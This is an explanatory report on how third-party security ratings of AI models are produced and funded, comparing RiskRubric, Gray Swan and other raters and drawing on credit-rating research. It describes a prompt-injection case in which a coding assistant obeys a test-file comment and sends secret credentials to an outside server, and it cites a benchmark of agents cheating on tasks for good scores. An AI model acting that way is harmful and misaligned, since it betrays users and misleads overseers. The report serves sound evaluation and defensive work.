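# How Reliable Are Third-Party Security Ratings of AI Models, and Who Checks the Raters?

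## What is a third-party model security rating, and how is the score produced?

A third-party model security rating is a published score, grade or rank for how well an AI model resists misuse and attack, produced by an organisation that did not build the model. Security companies, nonprofits and analysts publish these ratings, mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Buyers use the ratings to choose between models. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models to draft replies to patients, and a rating site gives Model 1 a B and Model 2 an A. The hospital has no staff who could spend a month attacking both models, so it may well decide based on the grades.

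RiskRubric is a one-page report card from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, that grades AI models from A to F. In *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, Sima (2025) presents it as an answer to the buyer's question, "Can I trust this model for my data and my customers?" Each grade results from a long series of decisions, most of which a reader can't see from the letter alone.

### From a list of harms to a letter

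The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the tests, first decides which failures count. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains benchmarks for the AI industry, covers eleven categories of harm, from violent crime to privacy (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Its benchmark omits specialised advice, including medical advice, because the underlying standard requires only a disclaimer there, and an attacker will ignore disclaimers. This omission is sensible for a jailbreak test, but it excludes the hospital's most obvious worry. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, tests a much narrower range of failures, covering help with weapons of mass destruction and with hacking. The security company Snyk looks for leaked passwords, deleted files and biased answers, among other things.

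The score depends on the individual requests as well as the categories. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model does nothing wrong by answering that request, but the answer counts against it.

Next the operator assembles attacks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for weapon-making instructions presented as a scene in a novel. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Hofer, Fischer and Baader illustrate Snyk's method in *How We Evaluate Model Risk* with a coding assistant whose user asks it to repair a failing test. A comment in the test file tells automated agents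 to first send the project's file of secret credentials to an outside server. The assistant complies, although the user did nothing suspicious and the attacker never communicated with it directly.

Some operators test models on a fixed list of prompts. For MLCommons, Maple and colleagues began with about 12,000 public prompts and ran them on twelve models. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, then favoured those that most models handled safely. Two reviewers chose 24 per category, 264 in all. The team then used known jailbreak techniques to turn each prompt into attack prompts, choosing the configuration of each technique that had succeeded most often in trials. This is a good way to build a test that separates strong models from weak ones, but it does not estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because the prompts are not a sample of ordinary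 use.

Snyk's attacks adapt to how the target behaves. One language model writes an attack, another scores how far the target went along with it, and the first uses that feedback to write a better attack. The software rewinds the target to the same starting point each time. The loop stops when an attack works or the computing budget runs out. A bigger budget can therefore raise the measured failure rate with no change in the model, which is why Hofer and colleagues call their own number a lower bound on risk.

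The score also depends on exactly what the operator attacks. A product name can cover several versions of a model, and the same version can behave differently with a different system prompt (the deploying company's standing instructions), a different randomness setting, or an extra safety filter. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who run the networking company Cisco's leaderboard, test base models without added guardrails so that the comparison is even. They acknowledge that some cloud hosts apply filters that customers can't switch off, in which case the score partly measures the host. Snyk gives its agents a system prompt with basic guardrails against prompt injection. Both approaches are defensible, but a hospital that plans to add its own filters would want to know which one the rater used.

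When sending the prompts, a rater has to decide how many tries each attack gets, which is one of the largest choices in the whole process. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail on one try and work on the next. If an attack has probability *p* of working on one try, the chance that it works at least once in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes 98% over 392 tries. They took the 392 from a real comparison in which one method had that many tries and its rival had one. They also retested the 160 requests, 31% of which the earlier study had reported as working on the model Llama 2 7B Chat with one try each and no jailbreak. They sent the same plain requests fifty times each at a high randomness setting, counted a request as successful if any try worked,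 and got 83%. Their judge differed from the earlier study's, but that is unlikely to account for a gap that size.

A judge is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an attack worked. Maple and colleagues point out that there is no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require a real attempt at the task or a response that actually achieves the harmful aim. MLCommons gives separate scores from 0 to 2 for whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. An answer can condemn a crime and still explain how to commit it, which a single yes-or-no verdict would hide. Where it can, Snyk avoids having to interpret answers by checking facts, such as whether the secret file reached the attacker's server. For free text it still needs a language model as judge,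 and judges get some answers wrong under any definition.

### The arithmetic

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that the judge marks as successful. Suppose the operator sends Model 1 a set of 200 attack prompts, once each, and the judge marks 24 as successful. The rate is 24/200, or 12%, and subtracting 12 from 100 gives a security score of 88. The judge marks 10 of the same 200 prompts as successful against Model 2, so its rate is 5% and its security score is 95. The operator then combines each model's security score with its privacy and reliability scores, weighting security at 60% and the other two at 20% each. An overall score of at least 90 earns an A, and a score from 80 up to 90 earns a B.

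| | Security | Privacy | Reliability | Weights 60/20/20 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 89.2 (B) | 90.0 (A) |
| Model 2 | 95 | 84 | 82 | 90.2 (A) | 87.0 (B) |

With equal weights, the letter grades swap. No experiment could show which set of weights is correct, because the weights express how much the operator thinks a buyer should care about each part. Real schemes do change their weights. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, announced a cut in RiskRubric's security weight from 25% to 20%.

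The weights are the most visible choice in the example, but the operator also picked the 200 prompts, allowed one try at each, defined what the judge should count as harmful, and set the boundary for an A at 90. If the judge had marked three of Model 1's 24 bad answers as harmless, with the original weights unchanged, the attack success rate would fall to 10.5%, the blended score would rise to 90.1, and Model 1 would get an A.

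Subtracting from 100 was a choice too, because it treats every successful attack as equally bad. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) objects to exactly this, with the comparison that breaking a bicycle lock should not count the same as getting at nuclear launch codes. F5, a security vendor, publishes a composite that also reflects how complex an attack had to be. Snyk multiplies the success rate by an impact score from 0 to 9:

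risk = 1000 × min(2.5 × attack success rate, 1) × impact / 9

A higher score is worse. Model 1's 12% attack success rate gives a score of 300 if the attack does the greatest possible damage, and 100 if the impact is 3. The score stops rising once the success rate passes 40%. Hofer and colleagues reason that an attacker can retry and needs only one success, so the difference between 10% and 20% matters more than the difference between 90% and 100%. They acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the model resisted or only that the failure would not have mattered much.

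Other conversions make a model's score depend on which other models it is compared with. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) rescales each part of its composite so that the best of twelve models gets 100 and the worst gets 0. The paper presents the composite as a description only and states that the best model gets 100 by construction. If the hospital's two candidates were scaled this way, as a pool of two, security scores of 95 and 88 would become 100 and 0.

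MLCommons instead measures how much a jailbreak raises the share of unsafe answers. It sends each harmful request plainly and then as a jailbreak, and calls the difference in that share the resilience gap. Across eight models, the share rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A model that already answers many plain harmful requests can have a small gap, so the gap means little without the plain-request rate beside it. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses dollars rather than percentages, and reports costs of about $58 and $278 to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests.

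Raters also use different labels for similar results. The rating site 0DIN labels Claude 4.5 Haiku "Moderate" after 187 of 1,385 attacks succeeded, a rate of 14%. Subtracting 14 from 100 gives 86, and Cisco's scale labels any score from 85 to 100 "Excellent". The two operators use different attacks, so their numbers are not comparable, but a buyer who reads only the labels would get very different impressions of about the same rate.

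### Who does the testing

An evaluation is first-party when a developer tests its own model, second-party when the developer hires an outside firm to test it, and third-party when an organisation with no contract with the developer tests it. Third-party evaluators often have only the access that any customer can get. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way, as AI researchers commonly do.

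International standards bodies define these terms differently from AI researchers. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the second party as someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. An outside firm that works on the developer's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Readers who see "second-party" in a procurement document should therefore check which definition it uses. The ratings discussed here are third-party in the AI researchers' sense.

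*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values third-party testing because the testers have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. This is an advantage, but it removes only one source of pressure, since a company that rates models may also sell the protection that a poor grade makes attractive. Outside testers also seldom have both much independence and much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, which seldom provide enough detail for strong assurance. When developers do grant more access, they can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

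### Ratings, audits, certificates and accreditation

A rating reports a measurement. In an audit, an outside party goes further by gathering evidence and comparing it with requirements set beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the word only for work with "deep, secure access to non-public information", which excludes nearly everything on a public leaderboard. Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is itself competent and impartial.

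UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems against the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. UKAS examines these firms, which in turn examine how companies manage their AI work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes these efforts as limited in scope. The certificate covers a company's management, so a company could hold one and still sell a model that fails on 24 of 200 attacks.

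A model security rating usually carries none of this. Cisco states that its scores do not guarantee that a model is safe or fit for a buyer's purpose. FAR.AI comes closer to certification because it sets a minimum standard, but it too warns that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. In formal schemes, ISO/IEC also recognises a scheme owner, which develops and maintains the rules and may also do the assessing. In a single-operator rating, one organisation sets the rules, runs the tests, judges the answers and calculates the score. RiskRubric used a single testing engine until the Alliance opened it to several in 2026.

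Two other kinds of product are related to model security ratings. Some tools scan a model's files for malicious code before anyone loads them, much as antivirus software would. These scans are useful, but Hofer and colleagues note that inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, reveals very little about how an agent built on it will behave. Report cards on AI companies grade policies and track records. RiskRubric once included some of this in its grade under the heading "Reputation", but Catteddu explains that the Alliance dropped that category because it mixed up a vendor's history with a model's behaviour.

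The hospital still has an A and a B, but both ratings would be As if three disputed answers out of 200 had been scored differently. The hospital has never seen those answers. It needs to know whether the score is right and who would catch an error.

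## Who runs the ratings, and who pays for them?

The hospital reads both grades for free, and neither model's developer paid for them, but the testing still costs money. CalypsoAI (2025), a startup since bought by the security vendor F5, describes an attack set of 10,000 prompts in its August 2025 notes. The company released a new edition every month. Most operators cover such costs by selling something else, which gives them an interest in how the scores come out.

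### Security companies

CalypsoAI's main product was a platform that monitors the use of a company's language models and filters out malicious prompts. One component, Red-Team, attacks models to find their weak points. CalypsoAI had raised more than $38 million when it used Red-Team to produce its first ranking in February 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI launches cybersecurity leaderboard for AI models* (2025). The chief executive, Donnchadh Casey, said at the launch that Red-Team had broken every leading model. CalypsoAI sold both the attack tool and the filter, so alarm about the results could bring it customers.

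A few months later CalypsoAI cut the public leaderboard to the ten best models. It reserved the other results, with details of which attacks worked on each model, for Red-Team customers. F5's research arm, F5 Labs, publishes the leaderboard's successor, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which also shows a top ten. If one of the hospital's candidates is missing from the list, the hospital can't tell whether the model ranked eleventh, ranked last or was never tested.

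Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests AI applications and blocks attacks on them. In the post that launched Cisco's leaderboard, Sambamoorthy and colleagues advise companies to add further protections to any model they deploy. The advice is sound, and Cisco earns money when companies follow it. Enkrypt AI, a startup with its own safety leaderboard, also sells red-teaming and guardrails, the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs.

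0DIN belongs to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and collects attacks from outside researchers. Its *LLM Security Rankings* reports that 0DIN has 2,183 active researchers and rejects 82% of their submissions. 0DIN supplies the accepted attacks to security teams as a feed, which it advertises in the rankings. Mozilla has long drawn most of its income from Google, which develops AI models and pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

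### A nonprofit, a benchmarking firm and a testing company

FAR.AI does not sell a filter. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes it as an independent research nonprofit and does not name its donors. FAR.AI does promote its own minimum standard, which it suggests governments could require when they buy AI systems. A nonprofit that exists to reduce the risks of AI will also find it easier to raise money when those risks look serious. This gives FAR.AI an incentive to make the risks look serious, though a weaker one than a sales target would.

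Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking firm, best known for comparing models on capability, speed and price. On 1 December 2026 it launched a Safety Index alongside a risk taxonomy it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists another 24 organisations that supported the taxonomy. Several of them, including AI21, NAVER and Nous Research, build models.

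These partners influenced the index as well as the taxonomy. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which the partners had named as their main concerns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy. Artificial Analysis has a reasonable argument for this limit, because people disagree about how a model should answer a politically loaded question. But the limit also means that companies with models to sell helped decide which failures the index would measure first. At least one testing choice is more likely to hurt a partner's scores than to help them. NVIDIA releases open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and Artificial Analysis tests such models without safety filters, while it tests proprietary models through the developer's own service.

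Raters also depend on each other. Cisco and Gray Swan both supported the Artificial Analysis taxonomy, and Gray Swan's own tracker sorts general risks into nearly the same five areas. CalypsoAI took its model performance figures from Artificial Analysis. A buyer who consults two of these sites is therefore not getting two fully independent opinions, at least about which risks matter.

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh startup, has the most direct dealings with developers. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). It also sells protection for models and publishes ratings of them.

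| Operator | Who pays for the rating | What the operator sells | Ties to rated developers | Conflict policy for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | F5 | Attack testing, prompt filters | None known | None known |
| Cisco | Cisco | Network and AI security | Supported a taxonomy by Artificial Analysis, NVIDIA and Microsoft | None known |
| Enkrypt AI | Enkrypt AI | Red-teaming, guardrails | None known | None known |
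| 0DIN | Mozilla | Feed of tested attacks | Mozilla's search income from Google | None known |
| FAR.AI | Donors, not named at launch | No protective product | None stated at launch | None stated at launch |
| Gray Swan | Gray Swan; developers sponsor some contest prizes | Private testing, protection for models | Developers as customers; a co-founder on OpenAI's board; joint benchmarks with NVIDIA | Written policy |
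| Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | Benchmarking research | Developed its taxonomy with NVIDIA and Microsoft | None known |

### Which way the incentives push

A company that sells protection gains when models look weak, because a model that resisted every attack would not need a filter. An operator that depends on developers, for money or for early access to their models, gains from being lenient with them. Both statements are inferences from what the companies sell, and no public evidence shows that any of the seven has skewed a score to suit its interests.

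The two pressures would distort a rating in different ways. A filter vendor wants buyers to believe that no model is safe enough alone, so it has a reason to push all the scores down and little reason to care which model comes first. Suppose a vendor picks harsher attacks that take ten points off both of the hospital's candidates. Their security scores fall from 88 and 95 to 78 and 85. Model 2 still leads, so the hospital makes the same choice, although it may also buy a filter it didn't need. (In practice harsher attacks seldom cost every model the same, so the order could change by accident.)

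An operator that wants to keep Model 1's developer as a customer has a reason to help only that model. Rescoring three disputed answers raised Model 1's grade from B to A, so a small favour is enough. Leniency towards one developer is therefore the more harmful bias for a buyer choosing between models, while a vendor's harshness matters more to a buyer deciding how much to spend on protection.

CalypsoAI's monthly notes give some idea of how a vendor interprets its own scores. In spring 2025 the average score fell by about 4%, and CalypsoAI acknowledged that its own improved attacks might be part of the reason. In the next edition the average fell by about another 6%, which CalypsoAI attributed to developers favouring performance over security. The scores in that edition gave this explanation some support, with GPT-4.1 at 51 and the older GPT-4o at 67. But a company that keeps adding attacks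 can't easily tell from an average whether the models got weaker or the test got harder, and the explanation CalypsoAI chose helps it sell filters.

Other results fit the theory less well. CalypsoAI's average rose by about 7% in June 2025, and the company reported this as good news. The scores in F5 Labs' current top ten range from 89.15 to 98 out of 100. These are only the ten best models, but a vendor that just wanted to frighten buyers would not publish such high scores.

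### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, the same day as the Safety Index. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish the results, so the tracker is entirely a single-operator rating. They keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models.

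The site links to a published independence policy. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the results, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that a written conflict-of-interest policy governs this arrangement and that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers.

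Because Gray Swan funds the tracker itself, no developer can threaten to stop paying for it. But a developer can stop buying private evaluations or sponsoring contests. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI put up the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest. Some of the money that Gray Swan spends on its public tests probably comes from the companies it ranks.

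The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI systems, has a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that its conflict-of-interest rules miss ties that scientific journals have covered for years. The rules cover people who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on an evaluation, but not someone who resigned from the developer last month or is waiting for a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about ties from the previous 48 months.

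Bak-Coleman reports that the nonprofit METR assessed Anthropic before the company's stock market launch, while one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate. Bak-Coleman found the case in METR's own disclosures, so METR had told readers more than the question required. His wider objection is that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. That problem is harder to resolve through disclosure, and AEF-1 has no remedy for it. The same worry applies to any rater that sells repeat testing to the developers it ranks, including Gray Swan.

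Gray Swan rates OpenAI's models, and its tie to OpenAI is closer than an ordinary customer relationship. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan and spoke for the tracker in the press when it launched. He also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The foundation confirmed in September 2026 that he still held the post. The committee has the final say over the release of new OpenAI models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

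Kolter has not hidden his two roles. A conference biography, Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, lists both. But a buyer who sees only the tracker's charts could easily miss them, and disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. AEF-1's question about simultaneous work would cover the conflict only if Kolter takes part in the evaluations and a board seat counts as working for OpenAI.

American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. Bak-Coleman explains that a panel member with a relevant tie, including a tie to a competing product, may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. The same rule at Gray Swan would keep Kolter out of decisions about how the tests score models from OpenAI and its competitors, which make up nearly the whole tracker. Excluding Kolter only from decisions about OpenAI's models would not be enough, because OpenAI's rank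 also rises when a rival's score falls.

Gray Swan also appears to rate its own product. The day after the launch, new prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)" appeared in the tracker's changelog. Nemotron is an NVIDIA model and Cygnet is Gray Swan's protection product, so the entry is apparently Nemotron with Cygnet added. Without Cygnet, Nemotron had the worst result on that benchmark, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed.

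A reader can find a model's bad score and the rater's remedy for it on the same site. Gray Swan wrote both the test and the defence, so a good result for Cygnet could partly reflect how well the company knows its own test. Including Gray Swan's name in the label is better than leaving it out, but a good result would be more convincing if another operator tested the protected model with attacks that Gray Swan had never seen.

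The tracker's results don't consistently favor Gray Swan's customers and partners, as they would if the rater were selling good scores. On a benchmark that measures how often an AI agent cheats on a task to get a good score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and OpenAI and Anthropic, both Gray Swan customers, took the first seven places. Google DeepMind is also a customer, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash came last at 62.8%. On prompt injection, newer Google models did best and NVIDIA's did worst, although NVIDIA is working with Gray Swan on 12 further benchmarks.

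Gray Swan's public contests are a better check, because the contestants don't know which model they are attacking and so can't favour its developer. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a set of anonymous models. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). Gray Swan still chose the scenarios and the rules, so the anonymity is good evidence that the attackers were impartial but weaker evidence that Gray Swan was.

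Customers could also gain an advantage even if no one alters a score. Gray Swan uses its contests to collect the attacks for its tests, and developers sponsor some of the prizes. If a sponsor receives the attacks that worked, it can train its next model to resist them, and that model will do better on a test built from similar attacks. CalypsoAI described a related effect in July 2025. A well-publicised attack called Crescendo was working less and less often, while two attacks that CalypsoAI had invented still worked well. The company suspected that developers were fixing the attacks they had heard of but not the underlying weakness. A sponsor's higher score would accurately reflect its model's resistance to the attacks in the test but overstate its resistance to new ones.

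### What credit ratings show about payment

Nobody has yet measured how payment affects model ratings, but economists have studied how it affects bond ratings. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and agencies such as Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Moody's grade how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay it. Both agencies once made their money by charging investors to read the grades. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974.

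For about four years, the two agencies graded the same bonds while different people paid them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing S&P's and Moody's grades for the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. The comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced both agencies alike, such as a recession or a change in the kind of company that issued bonds.

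While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower grades than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The grades rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from leniency. If S&P had just become more optimistic, its grades should have risen for other bonds as well. The study is strong evidence that payment changed the grades, but weaker evidence that the new grades were worse, because S&P could have been too harsh before.

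Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied how S&P and Moody's responded when a third credit rating agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival. They compared industries where Fitch gained more market share with those where it gained less. Where competition increased most, the two older agencies gave higher grades. Their grades also corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

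One possible explanation is that an issuer with three agencies available can favour the most generous one. Another is that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation when competition has cut the profits that a good reputation brings. The study can't fully separate these explanations, or rule out that Fitch grew fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons. But it undermines the assumption that adding raters is enough to improve ratings, which is relevant to RiskRubric's move from one scanner to several.

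Neither result transfers directly to AI models. An issuer normally asks for its credit rating and pays for it, while a model developer usually does neither. A developer that dislikes F5's method can't stop F5 from publishing a score by hiring a more lenient rater, although it can choose which score to quote in its marketing. Most model ratings are also free to readers, unlike S&P's when its income came from the people who relied on its grades. A filter vendor that publishes a leaderboard is more like a bond rating agency that gives its grades away and earns its money selling insurance against default. Such an agency would have a reason to grade too harshly, and neither study tested for that.

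Competition may also affect AI security ratings differently from bond ratings. In the bond market, it rewarded generous ratings. Free leaderboards compete for attention, and a finding that a $58 attack broke a famous model will attract more of it than a finding that little has changed since last month. Competition among leaderboards could therefore reward dramatic findings, though no study has tested this.

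The bond evidence is most useful where developers do pay, as when Gray Swan sells private evaluations to companies that it also ranks in public. If payment had the same effect there, leniency would be concentrated among the largest customers and the models whose grades it could raise, such as the hospital's Model 1, which missed an A by less than a point.

A researcher could look for this by copying the S&P comparison. They would take two raters that score the same models and check whether one rater's scores for a developer rose relative to the other's after that developer became its customer. The main obstacle is that customer contracts are usually confidential. Checking accuracy, as Becker and Milbourn did, would be harder still. Bond defaults are public, so anyone can see which grades were wrong, but a company may never announce a break-in through its AI model, or even know about it.

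## What did RiskRubric learn from relying on one scanner?

The Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit that doesn't sell a filter, but it still needed someone to attack the AI models it wanted to grade. For the first version of RiskRubric, it relied on a company that sells protection for AI systems, so the ratings could have been subject to the same conflicts of interest as a vendor's leaderboard. In 2026 the Alliance announced that several organisations would do the testing instead.

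### The first version

The Alliance introduced RiskRubric in August 2025 with grades for more than 40 models, and had graded more than 150 by 18 September, when it declared the site generally available. A scanner, the automated system that sends test prompts to a model and scores the answers, tested each model with more than 1,000 prompts for reliability and more than 200 adversarial ones. The results fed into six "pillars", each scored from 0 to 100, and a weighted average of the six became a grade from A to F. As Sima describes them, transparency covered what a developer had published about its data, training and licence; reliability, how much a model's answers varied; security, prompt injection, jailbreaks and hostile code; privacy, leaks of training data and requests for personal details; safety, filters for harmful content; and reputation, the model's history.

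Noma Security, a startup, almost certainly ran the scanner. Cloud Security Alliance and Noma Security's *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (2025) calls Noma the "technical backbone" of the project's assessment engine. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) credits Noma's tools with automating the tests. Haize Labs, another security company, supplied attack methods, and Harmonic Security advised on privacy. Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025) describes the roles slightly differently, crediting Haize Labs with the infrastructure and Noma with the red-teaming and the list of risks.

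Noma sells software that monitors a company's AI systems and protects them while they run. In the launch release, Noma's Gal Moyal recommended this kind of protection for the risks the ratings would reveal. Sima called the assessments "vendor-neutral" in the same release. That was fair if he meant neutral between model developers, who didn't have to submit their models or pay, but less fair as a description of the whole project, because all three of the Alliance's partners sold AI security.

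Total scores in the first results ran from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, and 54% of models earned an A or a B, so the results don't look like an attempt to frighten buyers. But they are hard to interpret because they all come from one scanner. For example, Hugging Face noticed that models with strong security scores almost always had strong safety scores too, and concluded that safety seems to be a by-product of good security.

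This may be true, but the scanner tested both pillars with adversarial prompts, and automated judges marked the answers. Suppose a judge tends to pass any answer that opens with a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. A model that often opens with warnings will then get undeserved credit on both pillars, and the two scores will rise together. With only one scanner, nobody can tell how much of the pattern comes from the models and how much from the judge.

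### What outsiders could check

Along with its letter grades, the Alliance published some information about how it reached them. In *RiskRubric*, Reavis (2025) announced a white paper on the method, which he called a first step toward full transparency. He also described the evidence behind three of the indicators, the individual measurements that make up a pillar. For prompt injection, the scanner logged transcripts of the model ignoring its restrictions. For misinformation, it compared answers with trusted references, and for leaks of personal information, it labelled each leak by severity.

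The hospital would need those transcripts to settle its three disputed answers. In the launch post, Sima offered report cards immediately, detailed test logs "in the coming months", and full test data for enterprise users. So at launch a reader could study how the scanner was supposed to work but not check whether it had judged a particular answer correctly.

The public descriptions of the method were also inconsistent. Sima promised monthly updates. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes Moyal describing a full monthly re-test plus a scan whenever a developer releases a new version. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes daily scoring. These could all be true if the site recalculated scores daily from older tests, but then a new date on a score would not have meant new evidence. The overview also calls the assessments "expert-verified", while Moyal described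 automated judges.

A more important uncertainty is how many attacks the engine ran. Moyal said that it probed 125 risky behaviours with thousands of adversarial prompts per model, while the launch materials cite more than 200 adversarial tests. If those were 200 single prompts, each behaviour got fewer than two on average, which is far too few to show whether a model resists any one of them. If each test was a scenario with many prompts, the evidence was much better, but buyers had no easy way to know which kind of test was used.

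Still, Arnault Chazareix, an engineering manager at the security company GitGuardian, told ReversingLabs that RiskRubric is probably better than "what most people currently do, which is nothing."

### The case for several scanners

In June 2026, nine months after RiskRubric became generally available, Catteddu, the Alliance's chief technology officer, wrote that one engine meant "a single viewpoint, a single point of failure, and a constraint on growth". The viewpoint is limited because an engine finds only the failures its designers thought to look for. Relying on one engine also means that one faulty judge can distort every grade on the site, and that the ratings stop if the company behind the engine loses interest. Growth is constrained because one company can test only a limited number of products.

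All this is sensible, but Catteddu supported it only with argument. He gave no example of a grade that the first engine got wrong and didn't estimate how many wrong grades there might be. The Alliance could have measured the problem by running a second engine on the same 150 models and publishing the differences. Without that comparison, it knows that relying on one scanner is risky in principle, but not how much this harmed RiskRubric's grades.

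Under version 2, the Cloud Security Alliance governs the method, which makes it the scheme owner, and other organisations run the scanners. The first three are Deloitte Italy, part of the accounting and consulting group, and the AI security companies PointGuard AI and Tumeryk. The Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases scores on an attack's impact, likelihood and success rate.

Version 2 also rates AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and MCP servers, which use a standard called the Model Context Protocol to connect a model to tools and data. The hospital might use an MCP server to let its model look up appointments. That server could give patient records to anyone who requested them, even if the model resisted every jailbreak.

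The Alliance planned to open the new platform in the third quarter of 2026, but by late November it had apparently announced no launch. The website of the CSAI Foundation, the Alliance's AI arm, was then still featuring its projects from August, and RiskRubric was not among them. The foundation probably hadn't dropped RiskRubric, because it had listed it among its main products in August. The platform may have launched quietly, but a delay is more likely.

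It is also unclear whether the first engine will continue. Noma, Haize Labs and Harmonic Security are not among the partners for version 2, and Catteddu mentioned the old engine in the announcement without naming Noma or explaining what will happen to it. This matters to anyone tracking a model over time. If a model scored 85 under Noma's engine and scores 78 under Tumeryk's, the model may have become weaker or Tumeryk's attacks may be harder. The Alliance could distinguish between these explanations by running both engines on the same models for a few months.

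### A lower score for an unchanged model

Version 2 would change many scores even if the test results were identical, because it uses different pillars and weights. It drops the reputation pillar and adds "excessive agency", which measures whether a system stays within the limits of its task. The table shows both sets of weights applied to an invented model.

| Pillar | Pillar score | Old weight | Old points | New weight | New points |
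|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 60 | 15% | 9.00 | 16% | 9.60 |
| Reliability | 85 | 20% | 17.00 | 16% | 13.60 |
| Security | 90 | 25% | 22.50 | 20% | 18.00 |
| Privacy | 85 | 20% | 17.00 | 16% | 13.60 |
| Safety | 80 | 15% | 12.00 | 16% | 12.80 |
| Reputation | 95 | 5% | 4.75 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Excessive agency | 55 | 0% | 0.00 | 16% | 8.80 |
| **Total** | | | **82.25** | | **76.40** |

The total falls by almost six points, although the model hasn't changed. To keep its old total, the model would need to score about 91.6 on excessive agency instead of 55. If a B starts at 80, which is consistent with the grades Hugging Face reported, the model also loses its B.

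The new weights may well be better. An agent that exceeds its instructions can do serious damage, and the old weights left this out. But the right weight depends on the use. If a nurse at the hospital checks every draft before sending it, excessive agency matters much less than if the model sent messages itself. Security and privacy, probably the hospital's main concerns, fall from 45% of the total to 36%. Catteddu plans to adjust the scoring for models, MCP servers and agents separately. This would help, but it wouldn't account for two hospitals using the same model in very different ways.

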